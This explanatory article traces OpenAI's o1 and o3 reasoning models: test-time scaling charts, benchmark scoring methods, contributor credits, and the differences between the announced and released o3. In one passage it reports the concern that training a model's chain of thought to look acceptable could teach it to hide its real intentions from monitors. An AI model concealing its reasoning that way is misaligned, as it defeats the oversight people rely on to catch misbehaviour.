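# Who led and was credited on OpenAI's o1 and o3 launches, 2024 to 2025

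## What were o1 and o3, and what does test-time scaling mean?

OpenAI o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Before o1, it had improved its models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text. With o1, it reported that accuracy also rose when a trained model used more computing power to answer a question. The computing power used at that stage is called test-time compute, and using more of it to raise accuracy is called test-time scaling.

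OpenAI released the family in stages over seven months. The last column below gives the shutdown date OpenAI set for each model in its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the models.

| Model | Public date | API shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 28 July 2025 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 27 October 2025 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
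| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| o3 | announced 20 December 2024, released 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 |

In its September product announcement, OpenAI (2024) said it was "resetting the counter back to 1" with the name o1. It published its technical claims the same day in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the full o1 on a livestream on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024). The software developer Simon Willison (2024) covered the o3 event of 20 December in *Live blog*; the rumour beforehand was that OpenAI might skip "o2" because a global brand already had the name. The smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI (2025) released on 31 January, was the first reasoning model available to ChatGPT's free users. OpenAI's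 April post introducing o3 and o4-mini (2025) now opens with a notice that neither is still available in ChatGPT.

OpenAI removed o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and is scheduled to remove o3 on 26 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI also deprecated both models in the API, which by its definition means that it has announced their retirement but developers can use them until the shutdown date. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list for developers.

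### How a reasoning model works

As with any large language model, training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The contents of o1's collection are known only in outline. In the o1 system card, a safety report on the model, OpenAI (2024) mentions public web data, scientific literature, "reasoning data", paywalled archives it accessed through partnerships, and datasets it made itself.

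A pretrained model can already do some reasoning if a user asks for it. OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo gave an example in an October 2024 talk with the same title as OpenAI's research post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). He used 2021 slides about GPT-3, a much earlier model. In one problem, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilos a bag. GPT-3 gave the day's sales as 46 kilos, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it wrote down 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, then the correct total of 322. Nobody had retrained the model between the two answers. The extra text improved the answer because a language model performs another round of computation for each piece of text it produces, and each later piece can draw on the earlier ones.

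The trick was fragile. The chains were short, and a wrong step often went uncorrected. There was also little good material to learn from because, as Parascandolo pointed out, people rarely write down their inner monologue. Reinforcement learning gets around that shortage because no human has to supply an ideal chain of thought for the model to copy. The model attempts problems a very large number of times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the chains that lead to good answers more likely. Ahmed El-Kishky, another OpenAI researcher at the talk, said that o1 developed habits through this training such as going back to fix a mistake, dropping an approach that leads nowhere, and splitting a hard problem into smaller ones.

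When given a question, a conventional chatbot starts answering at once, while a reasoning model first produces its chain of thought. The chain can be short or very long, and a longer one takes more computing power and time. Users of o1-preview could not control the length. With o3-mini, OpenAI gave developers a choice of low, medium or high "reasoning effort". In competition mathematics, o3-mini was comparable to o1-mini on low and to o1 on medium, and better than both on high. Subscribers to a $200-a-month plan could also use o1 pro mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder".

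### The two charts

The case for test-time scaling initially rested on two charts near the top of OpenAI's September research post. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, when the model gets a single attempt at each problem (pass@1). One chart plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against test-time compute. In both, accuracy rises steadily as compute increases.

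The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiplications. A straight line on such a chart has the form

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. To gain b points a developer multiplies compute by ten; to gain 3b points, by a thousand. The line cannot run on for ever either, because accuracy stops at 100%.

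OpenAI's caption says that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute. A day later ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of visual puzzles for testing AI, wrote in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that compute has to grow exponentially for accuracy to grow in a straight line. Both describe the same fact correctly, but the second makes the result look much less impressive. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, attributes some of the excitement about o1 and o3 to people misreading charts of this kind.

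The line for test-time compute is steeper than the line for training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data and found that the gain from 100 times more test-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. In the formula, this makes b about half as large for training. The comparison makes test-time compute look better than it is in one respect, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time somebody asks a question. Ord therefore expected most further gains from this method to raise the cost of running the models.

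For o3, OpenAI reported another tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning at the time of answering, with clear gains from each. *How far can reasoning models scale?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, examines a chart from the o3 livestream and concludes that its compute axis probably counts only reinforcement learning. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but still scored around 25% on the AIME, which would be hard to believe if the axis showed total training compute. Epoch AI found no hard information about the absolute amount of compute.

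OpenAI published far more about the scores than about the method. The September post does not say which problems the model trained on, who or what scored its attempts, or how OpenAI varied test-time compute in the second chart. ARC Prize also asked how OpenAI selected the chains of thought to train on, and noted that the company had fixed the amount of test-time compute in the released models without telling developers the level. ARC Prize guessed that the training scores came from automatic checks in mathematics and code and from human labels elsewhere, and that o1 might run some kind of search while answering. Outsiders had little to check these guesses against, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of each chain of thought. Its stated reasons for hiding the originals were user experience, the option of monitoring unedited chains for signs of misbehaviour, and competitive advantage.

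### One long chain, or many attempts

"More test-time compute" can mean that the model writes a longer chain of thought before giving one answer, or that it attempts the same problem many times and some rule picks one of the answers. A longer chain lets the model build on its earlier steps and correct them, but the steps have to come one after another, so the user waits longer. Separate attempts can run in parallel, so they increase the cost more than the wait, and how much they help depends on how well the rule picks among them.

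The vertical axis of OpenAI's test-time chart is pass@1, so it concerns one answer per problem. The same post also reports what happened when OpenAI added more attempts on the 2024 AIME:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 1.8 |
| o1, one attempt | 74% | 11.1 |
| o1, consensus among 64 attempts | 83% | 12.5 |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a learned scorer | 93% | 13.9 |

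GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model without this kind of reasoning. The increase from 12% to 74% is by far the largest in the table, and it combines the effects of o1's reinforcement learning and the long chain of thought it wrote for each problem. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time setting unless it said otherwise, so even the single attempt used a lot of compute.

With consensus, or consensus@64, the model answers each problem 64 times and its most common answer is scored. AIME answers are whole numbers, so matching answers are easy to count. The chosen answer can be correct even when most attempts fail, for example if 25 attempts reach the right number and the other 39 are spread over many wrong ones. But if 30 of those 39 gave the same wrong answer, that answer would be chosen instead. Consensus required 64 times as many attempts and raised o1's score by about one and a half problems out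 of 15.

The last row uses a different rule, in which a learned scoring function ranks 1,000 attempts and only the top one counts. A correct answer that appears only a few times can still win if it scores highest. OpenAI did not describe the scoring function. Both the number of attempts and the rule changed between the third row and the fourth, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed to the extra ten points.

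Voting does little for a model that seldom finds the right answer. In the post's appendix, GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one attempt and 13.4% with consensus among 64. (The main text gives 12%, which matches neither figure, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.) Voting also helps little on some kinds of test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt and 78.0% with 64. On the biology questions alone, voting lowered its score slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. One plausible reason is that GPQA is multiple choice, so there are few possible wrong answers and wrong attempts can easily agree.

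Programming shows the value of a good selection rule more directly. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on coding and tested it on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, with the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which 50 to submit by running them on test cases and applying a learned scorer. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection beforehand, the score rose to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. In that case the selection came from the contest's own grading, which a real contestant can't rely on.

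Sampling many attempts and testing them with a reliable checker had produced the same kind of curve before o1. ARC Prize pointed to Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each visual puzzle and tested them against the puzzle's worked examples. His accuracy also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. So the shape of OpenAI's test-time chart is weak evidence of anything new. The scores themselves are stronger evidence, especially the 74% that o1 reached with a single answer per problem. ARC Prize also concluded that once test-time compute can vary, a benchmark score means little unless it is reported with the compute used.

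OpenAI's announcements did not always meet that standard. The product announcement said that GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad and "the reasoning model" 83%. Those are the consensus scores, but the announcement does not mention the 64 attempts. The research post opens by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. OpenAI bases that rank on the score of 13.9, which took 1,000 attempts per problem, as the post explains further down. The September scores for o1 also came from a version still in development. The o1-preview model released in ChatGPT that day scored 44.6% on the same exam with one attempt and 56.7% with consensus, still several times GPT-4o's result.

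These numbers are now out of date. By April 2025 OpenAI was reporting 98.4% for o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini on the following year's AIME, with one attempt per problem and access to a Python interpreter. It warned against comparing those figures with scores from models that had no tools. o3-mini ranked second among the 91 models in Epoch AI's *o3-mini* listing when it was released and now ranks 124th of 240, which gives some idea of the pace of progress since.

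## Who led o1, and whom did OpenAI credit?

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, but its contributions page lists about 235 people who worked on it. Seven are credited with "leadership" of the research, and one of them, Jerry Tworek, is marked "overall". Sam Altman is credited only as one of eight executives. Several of the people involved have since given their own accounts. They agree that the decisive results came in 2023 but differ over whose ideas led to them. Altman and Tworek both give Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, a more central role than he has on the page.

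### Credit by category

The page has two parts, one for reasoning research and one for technical safety.

| Part | Category | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning research | Foundational contributors | 21 |
| Reasoning research | Leadership | 7 |
| Reasoning research | Core contributors | 47 |
| Reasoning research | Contributors | 93 |
| Reasoning research | Program managers | 2 |
| Reasoning research | Executive leadership | 8 |
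| Reasoning research | Supporting leadership | 8 |
| Technical safety | o1 safety leads | 8 |
| Technical safety | Safety research | 14 |
| Technical safety | Safety infrastructure | 17 |
| Technical safety | Preparedness evaluations | 17 |
| Technical safety | External red teaming | 3 |
| Technical safety | Internal red teaming | 4 |
| Technical safety | Safety leadership | 7 |

That makes 256 entries, but some people appear more than once. Seventeen have credits in both parts.

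The foundational contributors, in order of surname, are Ilge Akkaya, Trapit Bansal, Noam Brown, Hyung Won Chung, Karl Cobbe, Ahmed El-Kishky, Jonathan Gordon, Lukas Kondraciuk, Vineet Kosaraju, Hunter Lightman, Giambattista Parascandolo, Hongyu Ren, Mostafa Rohaninejad, Max Schwarzer, Daniel Selsam, Francis Song, Ilya Sutskever, Jason Wei, Kevin Yu, Shengjia Zhao and Wenda Zhou.

Besides Tworek, the listed leaders are Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, later its chief research officer; Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder; Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models; Szymon Sidor, Pachocki's long-time collaborator; and Liam Fedus. The 47 core contributors include Alexander Wei, who later worked on OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 93 contributors include Boaz Barak, who was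 also one of the safety leads. Lauren Yang and Mianna Chen were the program managers.

Pachocki and Chen appear again under executive leadership, with Altman, Greg Brockman, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew, Barret Zoph and Tal Broda. Supporting leadership consists of Aidan Clark, Aleksander Madry, Christopher Hesse, David Farhi, Jie Tang, Lilian Weng, Mia Glaese and Nick Ryder. Including the safety leads and safety leadership, 33 people hold some kind of leadership credit, so "a leader of o1" can refer to very different roles.

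The safety lists give more detail about what people did than the research lists, where OpenAI attaches no task or idea to any name. Preparedness evaluations test a model for dangerous capabilities, and red teamers try to make it misbehave. The page credits Joost Huizinga with internal red teaming, for example, but doesn't specify what Noam Brown did.

The page also doesn't define its labels. "Overall" most naturally means that Tworek ran the whole research effort. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* fits that reading, since it places him in the core group behind o1 and o3 and at the head of the "Reasoning Models" team. In the executive list, the word "organization" follows the names of Chen, Zoph and Broda, also without explanation. OpenAI alphabetized the names by first name, so their order has no significance. Ahmed El-Kishky comes first among the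 foundational contributors and Sam Altman seventh among the executives for that reason.

"Foundational" is the hardest label to interpret. No name appears in more than one of the first four categories, so OpenAI seems to have given each person a single research credit. Someone who did early work and later led a team would be listed only under leadership. The absence of Pachocki and Sidor from the 21 people listed as foundational therefore doesn't mean they joined the project late.

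OpenAI credits Sutskever as a foundational contributor and not as a leader, even though he co-founded the company and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024, four months before o1-preview came out. Perhaps OpenAI reserved "leadership" for people who were still leading when the model launched, but it has not said so.

In August 2025, TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* described the 21 as the most sought-after talent in Silicon Valley. By then Mark Zuckerberg had recruited five of the o1 researchers to Meta's new superintelligence unit, with some offers above $100 million. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the unit's chief scientist.

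### How the work began

Tworek's account of o1 goes back the furthest, to a staff meeting in early 2019. He described the meeting in an August 2026 interview with the programme MTS, which 许 wrote up at length in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年* ("Former OpenAI research vice-president: human researchers have two years left"). He recalled that Sutskever used the meeting to set out a route to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The plan, which OpenAI broadly followed when it built o1, was to train a huge generative model on all the data the company could get, then train it further with reinforcement learning.

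OpenAI already had some evidence, from a system that played the video game Dota 2, that reinforcement learning improved with scale. Pachocki and Sidor, who had gone to the same high school in Gdańsk, both worked on that system. Pachocki said in *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), an interview on the Before AGI podcast, that they had expected the simple approach of scaling up an existing algorithm to fail, and had wanted to learn from where it failed. It kept working, and the team spent two years scaling it.

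Reinforcement learning was slower to work on language models. Tworek said that when OpenAI began training GPT-3, his first thought was how to apply reinforcement learning to it, and that the original Codex, OpenAI's first coding model, came out of such experiments. But the data, algorithms and experimental set-ups held the work back, and for a long time the gains were small. Noam Brown similarly told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that years of research went into o1 and a lot of it led nowhere. In the same conversation, Hunter Lightman said he had begun with less conviction than Brown.

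Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022. According to TechCrunch, he was on a team called MathGen that was teaching models to solve high-school competition mathematics while his colleagues launched ChatGPT. TechCrunch says MathGen "is considered instrumental" to the reasoning models but doesn't say by whom. The team's existence is well documented. Alexander Wei told Scientific American, in an interview about the Olympiad model, that he worked on MathGen too.

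Pachocki (2026) gives the most precise date. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), he wrote that in mid-2023 a project named "RLSlow" produced the first results that gave OpenAI confidence it could scale the training of reasoning models. By his account, he and Sidor spent that night at the office, thinking less about benchmarks or products than about the prospect of seeing machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetimes.

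In a July 2025 podcast interview, Pachocki said that reasoning had been a big focus for "the past two years or so", which supports the date. He explained that when a user asked GPT-4 to think through a mathematics problem, it largely imitated how a person might write out the solution, because it had been trained to predict human text. The researchers wanted a model to develop its own way of thinking, suited to how it works. He said this took a great deal of bug fixing and "some insights from a couple researchers around OpenAI", whom he did not name.

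The public first heard of something like this in November 2023, the week OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. The Information reported on 22 November that OpenAI had a new model called Q\* (pronounced "Q star") that could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before, according to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, relayed a Reuters report that researchers had alerted the board to the discovery before it removed Altman. OpenAI did not explain what Q\* was.

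TechCrunch later treated Q\* and "Strawberry" as successive names for the 2023 breakthrough that led to o1. The notes to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview with Tworek, give the same sequence and say that he worked on the project when it was still called Q\*. RLSlow probably belongs to the same line of work, because the dates match and both Pachocki's essay and TechCrunch's account concern reinforcement learning on pretrained language models. That link is less certain, since Pachocki doesn't mention Q\* or Strawberry in his essay and TechCrunch doesn't mention RLSlow.

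Shortly after the breakthrough, OpenAI set up an "Agents" team under Daniel Selsam to develop it further, two unnamed sources told TechCrunch. OpenAI wanted AI that could complete complex tasks, and at the time it did not firmly distinguish reasoning models from agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The team's work then became part of the larger project that produced o1.

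That project needed far more computing power. Tworek remembered Pachocki telling him that GPUs, the chips used to train models, were now available, and asking him to find out whether the team's first promising result would scale. Tworek said that the offer excited everyone, that they worked three times as hard, and that each good result made the next one easier to pursue.

Lightman, describing the same stage to TechCrunch, said that research at OpenAI was "bottom up" and that the company backed o1 once the researchers had shown it evidence. Brown gave more of the credit to the leadership for being willing to keep investing through the setbacks. The two accounts are compatible, though they don't establish who supplied the ideas. OpenAI's leaders supported years of disappointing work, and when the researchers eventually found something promising, the leaders gave them more chips.

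### Whose ideas were they?

Altman gave the most direct answer in a blog post about Pachocki and Sidor, writing that the two "drove together with Ilya and Lukasz the initial ideas" behind the reasoning breakthrough. "Ilya" is Sutskever, and "Lukasz" is almost certainly Kaiser. Blockchain News dates the post to 9 September 2025 and cites its address, but it is a poor source because the same item wrongly reports that Pachocki and Sidor were leaving OpenAI.

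Of the four people Altman named as originators, three are on the leadership list and only Sutskever is among the 21 foundational contributors. If Altman is right, "foundational" cannot simply mean having the founding ideas. It may mean doing the early research that made those ideas work, which would fit Lightman and Selsam.

The post is limited as history, however. Altman does not say who had which idea, or when. He does not mention Tworek, Chen, or any of the foundational contributors except Sutskever. He was writing a tribute to two people who, he said, "have not gotten enough public credit", and he had a reason, as their employer, to praise them, because Meta had just hired away several of their colleagues.

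TechCrunch reports that the leaders of the o1 project included Sutskever, Chen and Pachocki, but OpenAI's page does not give Sutskever that role. The article does not mention Tworek, despite his "overall" credit. The people it quotes by name on the making of o1, Lightman and El-Kishky, were both foundational contributors who still worked at OpenAI, so the article naturally reflects the research teams' perspective.

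Its choice of Chen and Pachocki may also partly reflect the jobs they held by 2025. *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research*, a profile from the same month, calls them OpenAI's "twin heads of research" and notes that Altman is not building the technology himself. OpenAI lists Chen as a leader twice and TechCrunch does so once, but neither describes anything he did on o1.

Pachocki's part is much better supported. OpenAI lists him as a leader, Altman credits him with initial ideas, and Tworek says he provided the chips at the crucial moment. In his own account, Pachocki is modest about individual credit and does not say who ran RLSlow. He uses the account to argue for caution, opening with the story of the sober night at the office. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

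The argument may also affect what Pachocki emphasises about the launch. He now writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought mainly to protect it from training pressure. If a model's reasoning is trained to look acceptable, the model may learn to leave out its real intentions, which would make the reasoning useless for monitoring. He calls preventing distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output, a secondary reason. OpenAI's original reasons included both, but the ranking is Pachocki's and came two years later.

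Tworek has a different stake because he now runs Core Automation. The company is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. He therefore has an interest in saying that the methods behind o1 are not enough, and he does say so. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he concedes that scaling reinforcement learning proved less powerful than he first believed.

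That interest has little bearing on his account of who did what, because Tworek credits Sutskever with the original plan and Pachocki with the decisive support, and he no longer works with either. He also gives himself a central role, as the person Pachocki asked to scale the result, but OpenAI's own "overall" credit supports this. The main weakness of his account is that he was recalling a meeting from seven years earlier.

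Together, the accounts suggest that Tworek led the research effort, that Pachocki contributed to both the early ideas and the decision to scale them, and that Sutskever set the direction well before anyone could make it work. They give much less basis for dividing credit among the other foundational contributors, whose experiments turned that direction into a model.

### Where the leaders went

Two of the seven research leaders have left OpenAI. Fedus left in March 2025 and co-founded Periodic Labs, which applies AI to materials science. Tworek announced his departure on 5 January 2026, saying he wanted to do kinds of research that were hard to do at OpenAI, and then founded Core Automation.

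Pachocki was still chief scientist in September 2026, and Chen was speaking for the company at an OpenAI Forum event in March 2026. The latest evidence that the other three were at OpenAI is from 2025. Sidor was a technical fellow there in July. Kaiser gave the OpenAI talk *Learning Powerful Models from Transformers to Reasoners and Beyond* in October as a research scientist at the company. Zaremba joined Altman and Pachocki for a public question session that OpenAI (2025) released that autumn.

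The executive list has changed more. Murati left to found Thinking Machines Lab, and Zoph followed her there in late 2024. Zoph returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and left again in June (Fortune, 2026). McGrew now runs Arda, a start-up that builds AI for factories and was valued at $1.5 billion in October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*). Sutskever leads Safe Superintelligence, which he founded after leaving OpenAI.

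## What was announced as o3, what was released, and who was credited?

OpenAI used the name o3 for two different models. It announced the first on a livestream on 20 December 2024 and released the second on 16 April 2025. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the announced model scored 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on how many attempts it made. The released model's best complete result was 53%. OpenAI had credited contributors to o1 by category, but for o3 and o4-mini it published one alphabetical list of nearly 400 names and identified no leaders.

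### The announcement of 20 December 2024

The livestream was the last of twelve daily events, and OpenAI labels it "o3 preview & call for safety researchers". The public could not use o3 or the smaller o3-mini that day. OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access, starting with o3-mini.

Altman hosted the announcement. He called the arrival of reasoning models "the beginning of the next phase of AI", according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. Mark Chen, then senior vice-president of research, presented the main benchmark scores, and Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, announced the ARC-AGI result. Hongyu Ren, who Willison says trained o3-mini, then introduced that model. In the demonstration, o3-mini wrote a small program for sending itself requests, which the presenters used to have the model write and run a test of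 its own science knowledge.

Altman said o3-mini would launch around the end of January, "and full o3 shortly after that". OpenAI met the first date but did not release o3 until mid-April.

These were some of the scores from the livestream:

| Benchmark | Earlier result | o3, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | o1: 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | o1: 78.0% | 87.7% |
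| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | o1: 1891 | 2727 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | best earlier models: about 2% | about 25% |

Enterprise AI World's *Final Day of the 12 Days of OpenAI Brings o3 and o3-mini* reported that Chen also said o3 was 71.7% accurate on a test of real software engineering tasks, over 20 points better than o1.

The o1 scores for AIME and GPQA match its consensus@64 results from September, when o1 scored 74% on the AIME with a single attempt. OpenAI does not appear to have said how it measured o3's 96.7% on the AIME and 87.7% on GPQA. Its September charts used shading to distinguish single attempts from consensus results, which the Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's o3* (2024) says people commonly missed. The article describes the Codeforces rating as a consensus result from an undisclosed number of attempts.

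If o3's AIME score also came from consensus, o3 solved two more of the 15 problems than o1 did with consensus. If it came from single attempts, o3 solved about 3.4 more than o1 did with single attempts. The scoring method matters less for GPQA, where consensus had added less than a point to o1's score.

### ARC Prize's test of o3-preview

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best score by a language model rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On the chart Kamradt showed, o1 reached 32% at its highest setting.

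ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which it uses to check that a model has not just learned the public ones. OpenAI chose the two test settings, 6 and 1,024 attempts per task. ARC Prize later named this version of o3 "o3-preview".

| | 6 attempts per task | 1,024 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
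| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Dividing each total by the number of tasks and attempts gives the length of an average attempt:

33,500,000 ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 56,000 tokens

5,700,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 56,000 tokens

So at the higher-compute setting, o3-preview made more attempts at each task rather than thinking for longer on each attempt. Many of those attempts must have run in parallel, since the time per task rose only about elevenfold. ARC Prize put the increase in compute at roughly 172 times, or about 7.4 doublings, and the score rose by 11.8 points, an average of about 1.6 points per doubling. With only two settings, we can't tell whether the gain was steady between them.

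The same calculation gives a different result for ARC Prize's 400 public tasks, where o3-preview scored 82.8% at the lower setting and 91.5% at the higher one. The average attempt works out to about 46,000 tokens at the lower setting and 23,000 at the higher one. ARC Prize does not explain the difference.

It also does not say how o3-preview chose a final answer from its attempts. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, speculated that the model searched through possible chains of thought while another model evaluated them. Interconnects describes this as unnecessary and says o3 probably took the most common answer. In a thread reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* (2024), OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of scaling that training further. The attempts on the semi-private tasks were equal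 in length, which fits the simpler explanation, but a learned scorer could still have chosen the final answer.

The cost figures are rough because OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize has had to use other models' prices. Since December 2025 it has used o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. It previously used o1-pro's price, which a leftover figure in its table implies was about $600 per million tokens. At that price, the two settings would have cost $201 and $34,200 per task. Even at o3-pro's price, both settings cost more than the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize could pay a person. Its public leaderboard had a spending limit of $10,000, so the 75.7% result qualified for first place but the 87.5% result did not.

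The other complication was the training data. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, perhaps 300 puzzles. The AI critic Gary Marcus said that this raised "serious questions" about the announcement. Rhythm Garg, an OpenAI researcher, responded to the criticism by saying that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that the final model had no extra training for the test, and that the team had not been thinking about ARC when it trained o3. The training set is meant for training, and the 100 test tasks were separate. But ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without the puzzles, so it could not say how much they had helped.

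Chollet still called the result "a genuine breakthrough". He thought earlier language models could mostly retrieve and apply memorised patterns, while o3 could recombine what it knew to handle an unfamiliar task. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy. Even with 1,024 attempts, it missed about 9% of the public tasks. He also expected o3 to do much worse on the harder ARC-AGI-2, perhaps scoring below 30%, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%. He said AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

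### The release of 16 April 2025

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, opened the April launch with Chen, and six colleagues joined them in pairs. Altman did not present. According to the transcript in Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, Brandon McKinzie worked on reasoning about images and Eric Mitchell on post-training, the training that follows pretraining. They demonstrated o3. Wenda Zhou, who worked on reinforcement learning systems, and Ananya Kumar, who worked on the models' algorithms, presented the training and the scores. Two members of the agents research team, Fouad and Michael, showed Codex CLI, a coding tool.

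Fouad and Michael gave only their first names. Fouad is presumably Fouad Matin, the only Fouad among the contributors OpenAI listed, but the list has five Michaels. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*, gives surnames for Zhou, Fouad and Michael that match no one on the list, so those surnames are probably wrong.

o3's main new feature was the ability to use tools, such as web search and a Python interpreter, while it reasoned. McKinzie gave o3 a poster from a physics internship ten years earlier. The poster lacked the project's final result, so o3 estimated it from one of the plots and compared the estimate with recent papers. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* that Brockman said o3 and o4-mini were the first models that top scientists credited with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas".

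The presenters said the model had changed since December and was "not as benchmark optimized" as the version tested then, because OpenAI had made it cheaper, faster and more useful for ordinary work. They told viewers to expect "small disparities", including some higher scores. The new models still rated over 2700 on Codeforces, but o3's GPQA score fell from 87.7% to "over 83%".

OpenAI was more specific with ARC Prize. It confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, with four further differences that ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) sets out:

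| | o3-preview | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Test-time compute | Close to the maximum | Less; the December level is not available |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in training | 75% of the public training set | No direct training, though some indirect exposure is likely |
| Product tuning | Not tuned in the same way | Tuned for chat and product use |

The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium score counts seven tasks as wrong because the model returned no answer. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to easier tasks first. OpenAI had used high effort for the scores in its own announcement, so ARC Prize has no usable result at the setting that would make the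 fairest comparison.

The number of attempts probably explains only a small part of the fall from 75.7% to 53%. Even if the released o3 made a single attempt at each task, going from six attempts to one would have lowered the score by about 4 points, at the December rate of 1.6 points per doubling of attempts. The first few attempts may have added more than that rate implies, but the gap is 23 points. The other differences must account for most of it, and no published test separates their effects.

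On ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize had introduced in March, the released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. Chollet had guessed that o3 would score under 30%, and this version scored far below that.

### The FrontierMath result

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of them. The figure of about 25% reported for o3 in December therefore drew a lot of attention, and Noam Brown, one of o1's foundational contributors, said it was the result that excited him most.

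According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April, two days after the launch. The model scored about 10%, a substantial fall from 25%. Dataconomy reported this alongside Zhou's explanation that OpenAI had made the released model "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed. Zhou gave that explanation as part of a general caveat on the launch livestream, not in response to Epoch AI's result.

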